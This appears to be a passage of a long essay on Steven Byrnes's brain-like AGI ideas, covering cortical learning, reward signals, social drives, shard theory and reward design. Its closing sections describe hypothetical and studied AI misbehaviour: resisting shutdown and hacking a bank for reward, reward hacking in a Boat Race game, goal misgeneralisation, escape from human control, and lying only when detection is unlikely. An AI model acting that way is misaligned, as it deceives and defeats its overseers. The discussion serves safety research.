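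Other critics doubt that software could think like a brain at all. The philosopher Dorothea Olkowski, in *The brain is not a computer*, argues that the brain's signalling is too chemically complex, too slow and too entangled with the body to count as computation. Byrnes replies to similar objections that programmers could simulate hormones, or give an AI a virtual or robotic body. He also mentions Christopher Nolan, an Irish author who had quadriplegia all his life, but Nolan could still see, hear and feel, so his case shows only that intelligence doesn't require much control over one's limbs. Byrnes's main point still seems right, because computers can simulate slow chemical processes. But simulating all of the brain's chemistry could take a great deal of computing power, and it is not yet clear how much of it matters.

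A brain-like AI might also need a long period of learning, as a child does. A person takes about 20 years to become an expert. At ten times human speed, a single training run covering 20 years of experience would take two years, which is all the time Byrnes allows for engineering. Developers would probably notice many mistakes early in a run, but his estimate still depends on simulations that run much faster than a brain or on AIs that need less experience than a person.

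Finding something to teach the AI is probably a smaller problem, since it would have the whole internet to learn from. Children learn a great deal from adults, but they can also create some of their culture themselves. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the pupils developed their own sign language, and younger pupils made its grammar richer.

### AI that was not modelled on the cortex

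When Hawkins popularised the common cortical algorithm in 2004, the brain was the only known general-purpose learner. A uniform cortex was therefore rare evidence that such a learner could be simple. Transformers, which nobody designed by copying the cortex, now provide more direct evidence.

Transformers have also produced new mathematics. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and automatic tests score them. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. Language models have since proved major theorems.

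Language models are also speeding up AI research. The evaluation organisation METR examined this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR also tracks the length of tasks AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

Some executives say artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said something similar. Neither specified a definition or a test.

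Byrnes proposes testing whether an AI can write a business plan, found a company and build it up over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, without human help. In January 2026 he wrote that language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this. He also argues that billions of language models could not invent language and science from nothing, as groups of people did.

AlphaEvolve's result counts against the strongest version of this view, because the system produced knowledge that no human had. But people choose the problems it works on, and a program can score every attempt. Someone running a company has to choose goals and may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. Success in mathematics therefore doesn't show that a language model would pass Byrnes's test.

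Recent changes in expert opinion have had little to do with the cortex. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how excitement over OpenAI's first reasoning models was followed in 2025 by scepticism about short timelines. In early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

The date of brain-like AI could matter a great deal if language models stall, but it will matter much less if they reach superintelligence first. Astral Codex Ten predicts that AI companies will stick with language models as long as making them bigger keeps working, then try other designs within months of hitting a limit. By then they would have enough computing power to train a brain-sized model, so they could build a finished system soon after finding a brain-like algorithm.

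### What uniformity still affects

#### Learning from less data

By age 13, a child has heard or read roughly 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. That is about 150,000 times as many, although the comparison leaves out everything the child sees and touches.

How to interpret the gap depends on whether the cortex learns from scratch. If it does, the child's advantage must come from a better algorithm, better training signals or richer experience, and engineers might be able to copy the first two. If evolution has already filled the cortex with useful knowledge, the comparison is unfair because the language model has to learn in training what the child inherits. In that case, copying the cortex's learning rule alone would reduce the data a model needs by much less.

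Trained models can already learn some new tasks quickly. AGI Society describes GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goals and rules without instructions. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also used fewer actions than the median human. So a model can need far more training data than a child does and still learn a new puzzle efficiently.

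#### Continual learning

People's brains keep changing as they learn, whereas developers usually freeze a language model's connection strengths after training. In *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), Byrnes argues that this difference is fundamental. Suppose developers train a transformer on the moves of another program as it learns an Atari game over a million steps, and then freeze the transformer. It can copy those moves, but to reproduce the learning, its fixed connections would have to imitate a network whose connections keep changing. Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, or as they would be after a month of studying new mathematics, but not the years of learning that produce an expert in a field that doesn't exist yet.

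Commenters objected that a model can store new facts in a database. One pointed to work by the company Sakana, in which a second network quickly converts new information into small changes to the model's connections. Byrnes doesn't count either as real continual learning, which to him means acquiring new ways of thinking that build on one another without limit.

Byrnes's argument is convincing for a frozen model, but developers can also keep training a model on its own experience. He says such a system might or might not be possible and sets the question aside. The main technical difficulty is that new training can overwrite old skills.

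Others are more optimistic. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better memory notes and longer contexts will make a practical substitute for continual learning quite useful during 2026 and 2027. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem may be easier than it seems, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. If they are right, AI developers will have less to gain from the cortex's algorithm.

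#### Computing power

Joseph Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations a second would probably be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. At that rate, 20 years of experience would take

20 years × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year × 10¹⁵ operations per second ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, which is over 30 times as many. Carlsmith's figure could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, but computing power looks like a smaller obstacle than the missing algorithm.

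Electricity might not be a serious obstacle either. Astera, a research institute, estimates that the brain uses roughly 20 watts. A computer that used 1,000 times as much would cost about two dollars an hour to run at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Byrnes guesses that existing chips could run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of brain-like AIs once someone has the algorithm. Uniformity has little effect on these estimates, though a repeated module would be easier to run efficiently on identical chips.

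#### Using AI to find the algorithm

Uniformity might matter most if AI does the searching, because it would need to find only one compact algorithm rather than a collection of them. Byrnes notes that even ambitious automated searches for learning algorithms have explored a space of only about 100 bits, or 10³⁰ possibilities, which is tiny compared with the number of programs someone could write. But an AI that understands neuroscience and can write code doesn't have to search blindly. It could propose, simulate and revise a learning rule far faster than a human team.

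AI can speed up laboratory work less easily, since someone still has to raise the animals and record from their neurons. An AI good enough to find the cortex's algorithm might invent a better one first. That would bring powerful AI sooner whether or not the cortex is uniform.

### Projects that aim at brain-like AI

The Astera Institute, where O'Reilly works, has looked to the brain for missing principles of AI since 2020. Astera's *Neuro-AI* calls today's models "jagged" (uneven in their abilities) and much less efficient than the brain. One of the institute's research questions is how an agent can continuously adapt to a changing environment.

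Astera (2025) announced a neuroscience programme with more than $600 million in funding over ten years, led by Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain recognises faces. In February 2026, Astera's co-founder Jed McCaleb announced that Dileep George would lead its AI programme and promised the programme more than $1 billion over ten years (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). George came from Google DeepMind and had earlier co-founded Numenta with Hawkins.

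George's best-known result is from 2017, when he and others at the company Vicarious described a vision system based partly on the wiring of the visual cortex. It could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. On a test of reading text in photographs, it beat a deep network trained on about 300 times as many images.

Hawkins's followers have built a system called Monty, based on the Thousand Brains theory. In 2025 Niels Leadholm, Viviane Clay and others tested it on 77 simulated household objects. Monty identified the objects and their orientations. It could also learn new objects one after another without forgetting the old ones, and it needed far less computation than the deep networks in the comparison.

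We would expect these advantages if the cortex has a better way of learning from limited data. But both systems only recognise things, and deep networks have since improved enormously by getting bigger. It would be more informative to test whether copies of Monty's module could learn to plan or use language if we changed only their inputs, connections and settings.

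## How fixed reward signals shape learned values

Copying the cortex's learning algorithm would give engineers a learner with no goals. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from the innate reward function. But no circuit in the brainstem can recognise justice, and if people learn that concept from scratch, it is hard to see how the genome could attach a reward to it.

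### Pointing at a learned concept

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner compares the genome to engineers who want an AI to value trees (Turner, 2022, *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*). The AI will probably learn a concept of "tree", but before training the engineers don't know which of its connections will encode that concept, so they can't write a rule that counts the trees in its model of the world.

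The genome can specify detectors for cute faces and looming shapes. But Turner thinks it can't specify a circuit that fires when a person thinks about death, family or cheating on a partner, because the neurons that encode those concepts probably differ from person to person.

Byrnes treats this as a version of the symbol grounding problem, which Asterisk credits to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. Suppose Jun says that Xiu finds you attractive. If Jun had named Fang instead, the same kind of sound would have reached the same parts of your cortex, but you might have felt very differently. So a reward circuit would not be specific enough even if it were connected to the right cortical area.

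### From a taste to a plan

Byrnes's solution relies on timing. A fixed circuit doesn't need to find the neurons for a concept if those neurons happen to be active when the reward arrives. His example is how he came to want prinsesstårta, a Swedish cake:

1. Over many years, his cortex learned a model of the world by predicting its input. The model included patterns for cakes, bakeries and eating.
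2. When he first bit into the cake, taste signals went to both the cortex and the medulla. Fixed circuits in the brainstem responded to the taste and texture with a reward, salivation and other bodily reactions.
3. Certain groups of neurons, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, receive signals from much of the cortex and learn to predict what the fixed circuits will do. They had predicted only a mild reaction. The error changed their connections from whichever cortical neurons were active, including those that represented eating this cake.
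4. When he later thought about eating the cake, those neurons became active again, and the assessors predicted a reward before he had tasted anything. He now wanted the cake.

We can put numbers on this with the prediction-error formula, leaving out later rewards:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the estimated value of eating the cake, r is the reward, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves V. If V starts at 0, α is 0.2 and each slice gives a reward of 1, V is 0.2 after the first slice, 0.36 after the second and 0.488 after the third. V gets closer to 1 with every slice, but by less each time.

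Byrnes says he ate his first slice of a cake two years earlier and has wanted another ever since. A slow learning rate would not explain this well. The rate may be higher for a big surprise, or the cake may have had some value to him before he tasted it because it resembled other cakes he liked.

Wanting a cake also has to lead to buying one. An idle thought about cake often comes shortly before a plan to get some, and a plan often comes before eating, so both thoughts come to predict the reward. If eating has a value of 0.488 and the discount factor γ is 0.9 per step, the plan has a value of 0.44 and the idle thought 0.40. Moving from the idle thought to the plan therefore feels like an improvement, so the brain keeps the plan. Byrnes thinks people learn this general pattern early in life, so that a new desire immediately makes plans to satisfy it attractive.

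One objection is that a vivid daydream about cake probably activates the concept of eating it more strongly than a trip to a cash machine does, so on this account people should daydream instead of acting. Byrnes replies that people can tell fantasies from workable plans, so some signal in the cortex must distinguish them, and the assessors can learn that plans lead to rewards more often. That seems right, but he doesn't say what the signal is, so the account doesn't fully explain why people act.

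### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The formula is also limited because it stores a single value for each thing and changes that value only with experience. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested whether a learned cue's value can change without new experience.

Researchers trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever always appeared before a tube squirted salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Another appeared before sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

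The researchers then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any previous day, although salt this strong had never tasted good to them. Their response to the other two levers did not change. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, the rats partly lost interest in the salt lever.

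The formula alone predicts a much slower change. Suppose the salt lever has a value of −1 after training and salt is now worth +1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value after each new taste would be −0.6, −0.28, −0.02 and 0.18. The rats would therefore have needed four new tastes before they approached the lever, but they approached it before tasting the salt again.

Robinson and Berridge explain the result with a model that adjusts the learned value to the state of the body:

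Ṽ = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the value learned in training, V(next) is the value of whatever follows, and κ represents the body's current state. When the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is 0, so Ṽ is unchanged. If r is −1, V(next) is 0 and κ rises to 10, Ṽ becomes about 1.3.

But if κ applied to every cue, the sugar lever and the third lever would also have become more attractive. The rats must have remembered that the salt lever predicted saltiness, not just something unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge likewise say that the change depends on a sensory memory of the taste.

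Byrnes's scheme can accommodate this because it has many assessors. One predicts overall value, while others predict specific things such as a sweet taste or salivation. In the rats, one assessor could have learned to predict salt from the lever. The hypothalamus and brainstem could then combine this prediction with the body's need for salt and immediately produce a new value.

Other experiments seem to contradict the result. Robinson and Berridge note that salt-deprived rats often fail to repeat an action that used to produce salt, and start again only after tasting salt in their new state. Byrnes tries to reconcile the two findings in *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* (2024). He thinks specific predictions affect a rat's choices only a few seconds ahead, and longer plans depend on the stored overall value, which changes only with new experience.

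He suspects people are more flexible. Someone with nausea may feel some disgust when ordering a cake for next week, but can still order it.

The salt experiment is good evidence that an innate need can change the value of a learned cue. It is weaker evidence about abstract goals, because the tongue detects salt directly and the body has dedicated circuits for regulating it. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that training with the sugar lever may have taught the rats that a lever can be worth approaching.

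### Sympathy and approval

Social motives are much harder to explain, because no sense organ detects a friend's happiness. Byrnes offers a possible mechanism in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

Crude innate detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking first switch on a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that means roughly "another person". An assessor learns to predict this signal, so the signal can also come on when someone merely thinks about an absent friend.

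The brain must then work out what the other person feels. The cortex has learned patterns that represent one's own feelings, and an assessor has learned which bodily state goes with each. Byrnes suggests that the "another person" signal disconnects these patterns from one's own body for a fraction of a second, during which they settle on whatever fits the person one is looking at. If that person looks stressed, the pattern for stress becomes active and the assessor indicates stress. The fixed circuits can attribute this stress to the other person because the "another person" signal is on.

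Byrnes proposes that the fixed circuits also switch off the assessor's learning during that moment. Otherwise, the assessor would be trained on cases where the pattern for stress is followed by no stress in one's own body, and it would gradually stop responding to other people's feelings.

A simplified formula for the resulting reward is

r = f × a × p

where p is how pleased the other person seems, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is one's own bodily arousal, which tracks how important the encounter feels. Suppose someone is clearly upset, with p at −0.8, and a is 0.5. If f is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, a friend's distress gives a reward of −0.4 and an enemy's gives +0.4.

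*Social drives 1* (2025), a follow-up by Byrnes, divides these rewards into four kinds.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy: you want them to be happy | Approval: you want them to like and admire you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude: you want them to suffer | Provocation: you want to pick a fight |

The same circuit can produce both sympathy and a desire for approval because of when it is most active. Eye contact triggers it strongly, and someone who makes eye contact with you is usually thinking about you. The reward therefore often comes when a friend is pleased with you in particular, and you learn to want their approval.

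In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses approval to explain why people feel pride and follow norms. If a teenager's friends admire baggy jeans, wearing a pair is rewarding even when nobody is looking, because the teenager can imagine their reaction. Byrnes guesses that many people get small rewards like this thousands of times a day.

This works only if a thought alone can produce a reward. *Social drives 1* explains why evolution might have favoured this. An innate detector can respond to a spider in view, but not to one that has crawled behind a chair. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, people would learn to solve the problem by closing their eyes. Byrnes proposes that assessors feed back into the reward circuits, so that believing a spider is nearby is unpleasant in itself.

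Sympathy doesn't always make people kinder. Someone who finds a friend's suffering unpleasant can get relief by helping, but also by looking away, deciding that the friend is fine, or coming to see the friend as an enemy.

Beren Millidge has proposed a simpler account, in which empathy needs no special circuit. A friend's pain resembles one's own, so the values a person has learned for their own pain would also apply to the friend's. Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings for similar things, such as tofu and feta. Suppose watching a friend eat cake starts with the same value as eating it, 0.488. If no reward follows, the value falls to 0.25 after three occasions. Byrnes's objection is convincing as long as the brain can tell the two situations apart, as adult brains clearly can. Some other process must then keep sympathy from fading, though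 it need not be the circuit he describes.

### How to test the account

Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the assessors, but calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he says that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet discovered the neurons he proposes for telling friends from enemies.

There is some indirect evidence that fixed reward signals shape learned values. The hypothalamus contains circuits for parenting and for seeking company, and Asterisk mentions another, found at Caltech, that combines an animal's drive with social contact to control mating. Asterisk also describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which simple cues teach more complex concepts. The model starts with a detector for one object making another move, and uses it to learn what hands look like. It then learns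 to judge where people are looking, based on the assumption that people tend to look at hands.

Rats will free other rats from restraints, but only those they seem to feel friendly towards. Byrnes's circuit could explain this, but he admits that a simpler one could too. Rats might make a particular squeak when they are happy, which other rats might find rewarding. The spite half of his circuit would also predict that rats make an effort to harm rats they dislike, but he knows of no clear evidence that they do.

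He suggests finding the proposed neurons by locating an innate face detector and studying each group of cells that receives its output. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would make this much faster, and he thinks researchers could have one within years.

Researchers would then need to show what the cells do, which they could test by silencing a candidate group in rats that reliably free their companions. If the cells produce sympathy, the rats should stop freeing others but still press a lever for food. Activating the "enemy" cells should make a rat avoid or attack a companion it would normally help. A control experiment would have to check that the rats could still recognise each other.

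Differences between people might provide another test. Byrnes thinks one kind of sociopathy comes from unusually low arousal. In the formula, a low value of *a* weakens all four social rewards but leaves hunger unchanged. He also predicts, but hasn't checked, that people with low arousal care more about approval relative to compassion, because only strong cues such as eye contact affect them.

Measurements like these matter because the account is very flexible. Byrnes can explain why one person helps a suffering friend and another ignores one by assuming different levels of attention, arousal or friendliness. Unless researchers measure these independently, almost any social behaviour will fit the account.

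One reader argued that approval can explain why people follow norms, but that it is less clear why anyone first punished others for breaking harmless ones, such as fashions. Byrnes suggested in reply that people initially got angry with those who stood in their way. Others then learned to read anger as a sign of what someone values, so getting angry at a rule-breaker became a way to win approval. He admits he hasn't worked out how the first step turns a friend into an enemy.

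### Shard theory

Turner began from the same starting point but took a different direction, developing shard theory with Quintin Pope. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, summarises the theory in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in particular situations. For example, if seeing a friend smile produces a reward, your brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetitions, you have a friendship shard that favours similar thoughts in similar situations.

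Byrnes could accept most of this. Both accounts assume that the cortex starts out more or less random, and that the genome can attach rewards only to things that fixed circuits can detect. In both, people come to want the things that led to reward more than the reward signal. Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and doesn't define the agent's goal.

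In a talk on reinforcement learning, de Font Reaulx describes a puzzle about reward in people. Whatever plays that role has to be simple enough to match innate signals, but it is also supposed to be what people ultimately try to achieve. The puzzle is easier to resolve if reward only trains the learner, because reward can then be simple even when the things people value are complicated.

The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. *Shard Theory*, an overview, focuses on how an adult's values depend on what the cortex has observed and which reinforcement events it has received. Byrnes puts more weight on the reward function because people never stop learning. In *Social drives 1*, he argues that the brain soon unlearns a desire that stops predicting reward.

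Two children with the same reward function can learn to value dogs differently. The first dog that one child meets bites her, and she avoids dogs from then on. The other child meets dozens of friendly dogs and comes to love them. If the first child kept meeting friendly dogs, she would eventually come to love them too, but she avoids them. Past experience therefore matters most when a value determines what someone experiences next, as shard theory would predict. The reward function should matter more for things that people can't avoid, such as food and company.

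Byrnes also cites heritability studies. In the comments on *Social drives 2*, he says he usually explains differences between adults from the same culture by the strength of their innate drives, not by their childhoods. He thinks someone prone to social trauma would probably have been traumatised by something else if they had grown up in a different family.

*The heritability of human values* criticizes shard theory for implying that genes shape the brain mostly before birth. Byrnes replied that the innate reward function changes as people mature, as when sex drive rises at puberty. Turner has pointed out that mathematical skill is heritable too, although the genome presumably doesn't contain mathematics. Genes could affect skills and values by changing the strength of drives or the settings of the learning algorithm.

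The two accounts might also differ over social motives. Turner expects the fixed circuitry to be fairly simple, while Byrnes expects dozens of innate drives, including an elaborate one for sympathy and approval. If concern for others develops from many ordinary rewards, such as smiles, warmth and shared food, silencing one small group of cells should not eliminate it. The experiment with rats that free their companions could also help settle this.

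### Could evolution prepare concepts in advance?

Turner's argument would be much weaker if concepts formed in predictable places, a possibility he considers. Edge detectors always form in V1, shape detectors might always form in a certain place relative to them, and the concept of a person might usually form in a particular place further along. The genome could then connect a reward circuit to that place.

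He answers that this would fail in people born blind, who still care about other people even though their cortex develops very differently. This reply is weaker than it looks, because many higher visual areas, including the one for bodies, keep their usual speciality in blind people. The genome might therefore find a broad category like "body" by its location, but it would need far more precision to find "friend" or to distinguish Xiu from Fang.

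The genome could also identify a concept by what activates it. For example, it could specify a few crude features of a face and a rule that connects a reward circuit to whichever cortical neurons respond most strongly to those features. The circuit would then connect to the neurons for faces without the genome specifying their location. This is an exception to Turner's argument, but it is very close to what Byrnes's assessors do, so it supports Byrnes's account more than it challenges it.

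A reviewer of Turner's post made the related objection that evolution had built many control circuits before the cortex existed, and that the cortex partly learns by predicting the bodily signals those circuits produce. The reviewer concluded that the thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon activates old fear circuits without any special connection. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

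He once put the probability that the genome has access to several interesting mental events at 4 per cent. He raised it to 8 per cent after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3 per cent, partly because of an old argument about chicks. Chicks peck soon after hatching, and Konrad Lorenz considered this innate, but Daniel Lehrman cited research that traced it to movements the chick makes inside the egg. The example is a good reason to be careful about calling behaviour innate, though pecking is a simple movement, not a concept.

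Macaques raised without seeing faces did not develop face patches. This finding is more relevant because it suggests that their cortex had no ready-made concept of a face that a reward could be linked to. The concept of a "friend" could be different, since those monkeys could still hear and smell each other.

Researchers could test whether an animal has a prepared concept of a companion by silencing its innate detectors for faces, voices and smells throughout infancy, while leaving its cortex free to learn about the animals around it. Byrnes's account predicts that the animal would learn to recognise its companions but would not care about them in the normal way. If it did care about them normally, either another cue, such as touch, must have trained it, or the genome must have a more direct route to the concept.

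## Designing reward signals for brain-like AI

Evolution gave rats and people their reward functions, but a programmer would have to write one for a brain-like AI. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives the programmer could include into three classes.

| Class of drive | Examples | Do people have them? | Does Byrnes expect them in AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for competence | Curiosity, attention to people and language | Yes | Yes |
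| The rest of the human set | Sympathy, guilt, a sense of fairness, hunger, disgust | Mostly | Only if researchers work out how they operate and developers choose to add them |
| Found in no animal | Raising a bank balance, designing a better solar cell, obeying a supervisor | No | Yes |

An AI may need innate curiosity only early in training. Once it knows a lot and has a goal such as designing a better solar cell, it will look for new information anyway, because it has learned that this helps.

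### What developers would build by default

Byrnes predicts that developers will combine the drives needed for competence with newly invented ones, and leave out the other human drives. Researchers win jobs and grants by building capable systems, and he thinks an AI can be capable without sympathy or guilt. Nobody knows exactly how the brain produces those feelings, and inventing a new drive is much easier than working that out. For example, a programmer who wanted an AI to make money would put the bank balance in the reward function. This would work while the AI could think only of ordinary ways to earn. A more capable AI might hack into the bank, and it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

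Published research gives some support to this prediction. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to the reward functions in self-driving car papers from leading venues, and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) explains one source of such flaws. A reward that exactly matches the task, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise, often comes too rarely for an agent to learn from, so experts replace it with a more frequent one found by trial and error.

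But companies that sell AI also have reasons to make it behave well. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, point out that developers of today's leading systems already include training stages meant to shape a system's values. The prediction is therefore more convincing for early research prototypes than for finished products. Byrnes's deeper worry applies even if developers are careful. He argues that nobody yet knows how to write a drive, however benign it sounds, that would reliably keep a brain-like AI under control.

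### Competence without kindness

This would matter less if intelligence made an AI kind. Byrnes's main evidence that it doesn't is people with psychopathy, whom he calls high-functioning sociopaths. He has known a couple of them well. They understood science, language and themselves, and they carried out elaborate plans. He says such people can also say what is fair or honourable, but it doesn't motivate them. He cites Jon Ronson's book *The Psychopath Test*, in which attempts to teach psychopaths empathy only made them better at faking it.

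Some capable people plainly have little concern for others, which is enough to show that competence doesn't guarantee kindness, even though a few acquaintances and a popular book are thin evidence about psychopathy in general. These cases are less informative about an AI with no social drives at all. Byrnes says people with psychopathy still prefer manipulating people to manipulating toys, and they grew up in a society that taught them most of what they know. An AI with no interest in people might learn much less. That is a reason to give it a drive to pay attention to people, which Byrnes already counts as necessary, though an AI could pay attention to people without caring about them.

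Byrnes considers whether a very intelligent AI could reason its way to caring, and compares this to being told that you ought to put pebbles in your ears. You would keep asking why until the answer reached something you already cared about. He thinks social drives provide that stopping point in ethics. Some philosophers would reject the comparison because they hold that recognising a moral truth is motivating in itself, but people with psychopathy are a difficult case for their view.

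Byrnes mentions that some programmes make violent sociopaths less destructive by appealing to their interest in staying out of prison. This works because society is much stronger than any one person. The same approach would offer little protection against an AI that people couldn't punish.

### Hawkins's harmless cortex

Hawkins also divides the brain into a part that learns and an "old brain" that supplies drives. But he concludes that AI modelled on the cortex is not an existential danger. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he writes that the neocortex's model of the world "by itself has no goals or values". In Byrnes's paraphrase, the cortex is like a map sitting on a table, and greed and self-preservation come from the old brain, which Hawkins isn't trying to copy.

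The hamsters that kept their usual drives after losing their neocortex at birth support part of Hawkins's argument. But Byrnes replies that nobody plans to use a cortex by itself. Developers will attach some kind of steering subsystem to get useful work from it, and whether the whole system is safe depends on what that subsystem rewards. Byrnes also argues that Hawkins's book contradicts itself, because a neocortex without goals can't want a better future. Yet Hawkins describes "we", the model in the neocortex, as trapped with an ignorant old brain that could ruin our plans for one.

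One reader defended a version of Hawkins's idea, suggesting that if a cortex alone is safe, developers should build roughly that and direct it with something quite unlike an animal's drives, such as written instructions. This is a fair challenge to the claim that every useful system needs a reward function, because a model trained only to predict can already answer questions. It is less clear that such a model could run a company for years. Byrnes also thinks a learner that starts from scratch needs curiosity to find out anything worth predicting. His reply is therefore strongest for AI that explores and acts on its own, which is the kind he expects developers to want.

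### Exploiting the reward as written

A reward function can fail by rewarding something its author didn't want. AI researchers call the result reward hacking or specification gaming. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied it with a game called Boat Race, in which the player is supposed to complete laps of a small track. The player earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, while a hidden score measures whether it is going round the track.

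Four language models trained on the visible points all learned to step onto one arrow tile, step back and repeat. The two largest ended with about 22 visible points and a hidden score near 0. Completing laps would have given a hidden score of about 50.

Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration. The models found the trick immediately and never tried a full lap, so training had nothing better to reinforce. Their figures suggest that the reward function was also part of the problem. A larger model, tested without this training, completed laps and got a hidden score of 48 but only 24 visible points. If the runs were equally long, the reward function gave almost as much for stepping back and forth as for racing, so more exploration might not have helped much.

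### Learning the wrong goal

An AI can also go wrong when the reward function is correct. A brain-like AI would choose between plans using its learned value function. In an unfamiliar situation, that function may assign a high value to something that was only correlated with reward in training, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was usually in the top left corner. With standard training, the mouse learned to go to the corner and ignore the cheese, unless about 10 per cent of the training mazes had the cheese somewhere else.

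The reason is easy to see with numbers. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1 per cent of mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner misses at most 1 per cent of the available reward, so it has little incentive to change. The researchers therefore tried choosing mazes by the mouse's regret:

regret = best possible reward − reward the mouse actually gets

The regret is about 0 when the cheese is in the corner and large when it is elsewhere, so training that favours high-regret mazes gives the mouse more practice on the ones it gets wrong. The mouse trained this way learned to find the cheese even when only 1 per cent of the original mazes had it outside the corner. The best version worked in every game at every share above zero that the team tried, down to one maze in 100,000. But that version used a separate program to calculate the best possible reward, which would be very hard to do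 outside a simple game. In a more complicated game with keys and chests, one version that had to estimate the best reward did worse than standard training.

The method also works only if developers can stage the revealing situations and reward the AI correctly in them. For a powerful AI, the most revealing situation is a real chance to escape human control. Byrnes points out that a reward comes too late if it arrives after the AI has carried out an escape plan.

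Agents that learn the wrong goal can still have consistent preferences. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, some of them in two stages with different targets. Each agent then chose between pairs of objects, most of which it had never been trained to seek. A single score per object, fitted separately for each agent, predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Agents trained in two stages kept some of their preference for features of the first target, so later rewards did not fully erase earlier values, at least in these small networks.

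In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes notes that an AI that keeps adjusting its values to fit the reward will eventually fit the reward's mistakes too. If developers stop the adjustment early to prevent this, the AI keeps whatever values it has picked up so far, which may be wrong in a different way. Byrnes says he has no good solution.

### Copying human social drives

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (December 2025), Byrnes called for more work on these problems. He says a typical 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning devotes a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it. He sees the same imbalance in the neuroscience that interests AI researchers.

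His favourite starting point is the human brain, because its reward function produces compassion at least some of the time. Engineers could give an AI something like his proposed circuit for sympathy and approval, so that it would care about people for their own sake.

The main difficulty is that nobody has found the circuit. Even with a complete description of it, developers would have to decide how strong to make each drive. Byrnes expects extreme settings to cause serious trouble, as they do in people, and thinks finding the right balance would take trial and error. Tests could mislead developers, since an AI might feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans. The circuit he proposes also produces spite, so a faithful copy could be dangerous to anyone the AI came to dislike. So far this approach consists of hypotheses about the brain, and no AI experiments support it.

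### Rewarding obedience or a narrow task

The more obvious approach is to reward an AI for finishing its task and doing what its supervisors want, and to penalise it for lying. Byrnes objects that the penalty would apply only when the AI gets caught.

Suppose an honest report earns 1 point, a successful lie earns 2, and a lie that someone detects costs 10. If the chance of detection is p, the average reward for lying is

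2(1 − p) − 10p = 2 − 12p

Lying has a higher expected reward than honesty whenever p is below about 8 per cent. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the threshold to about 1 per cent. But an AI that can tell when nobody is checking can restrict its lies to those times, so no penalty will deter it.

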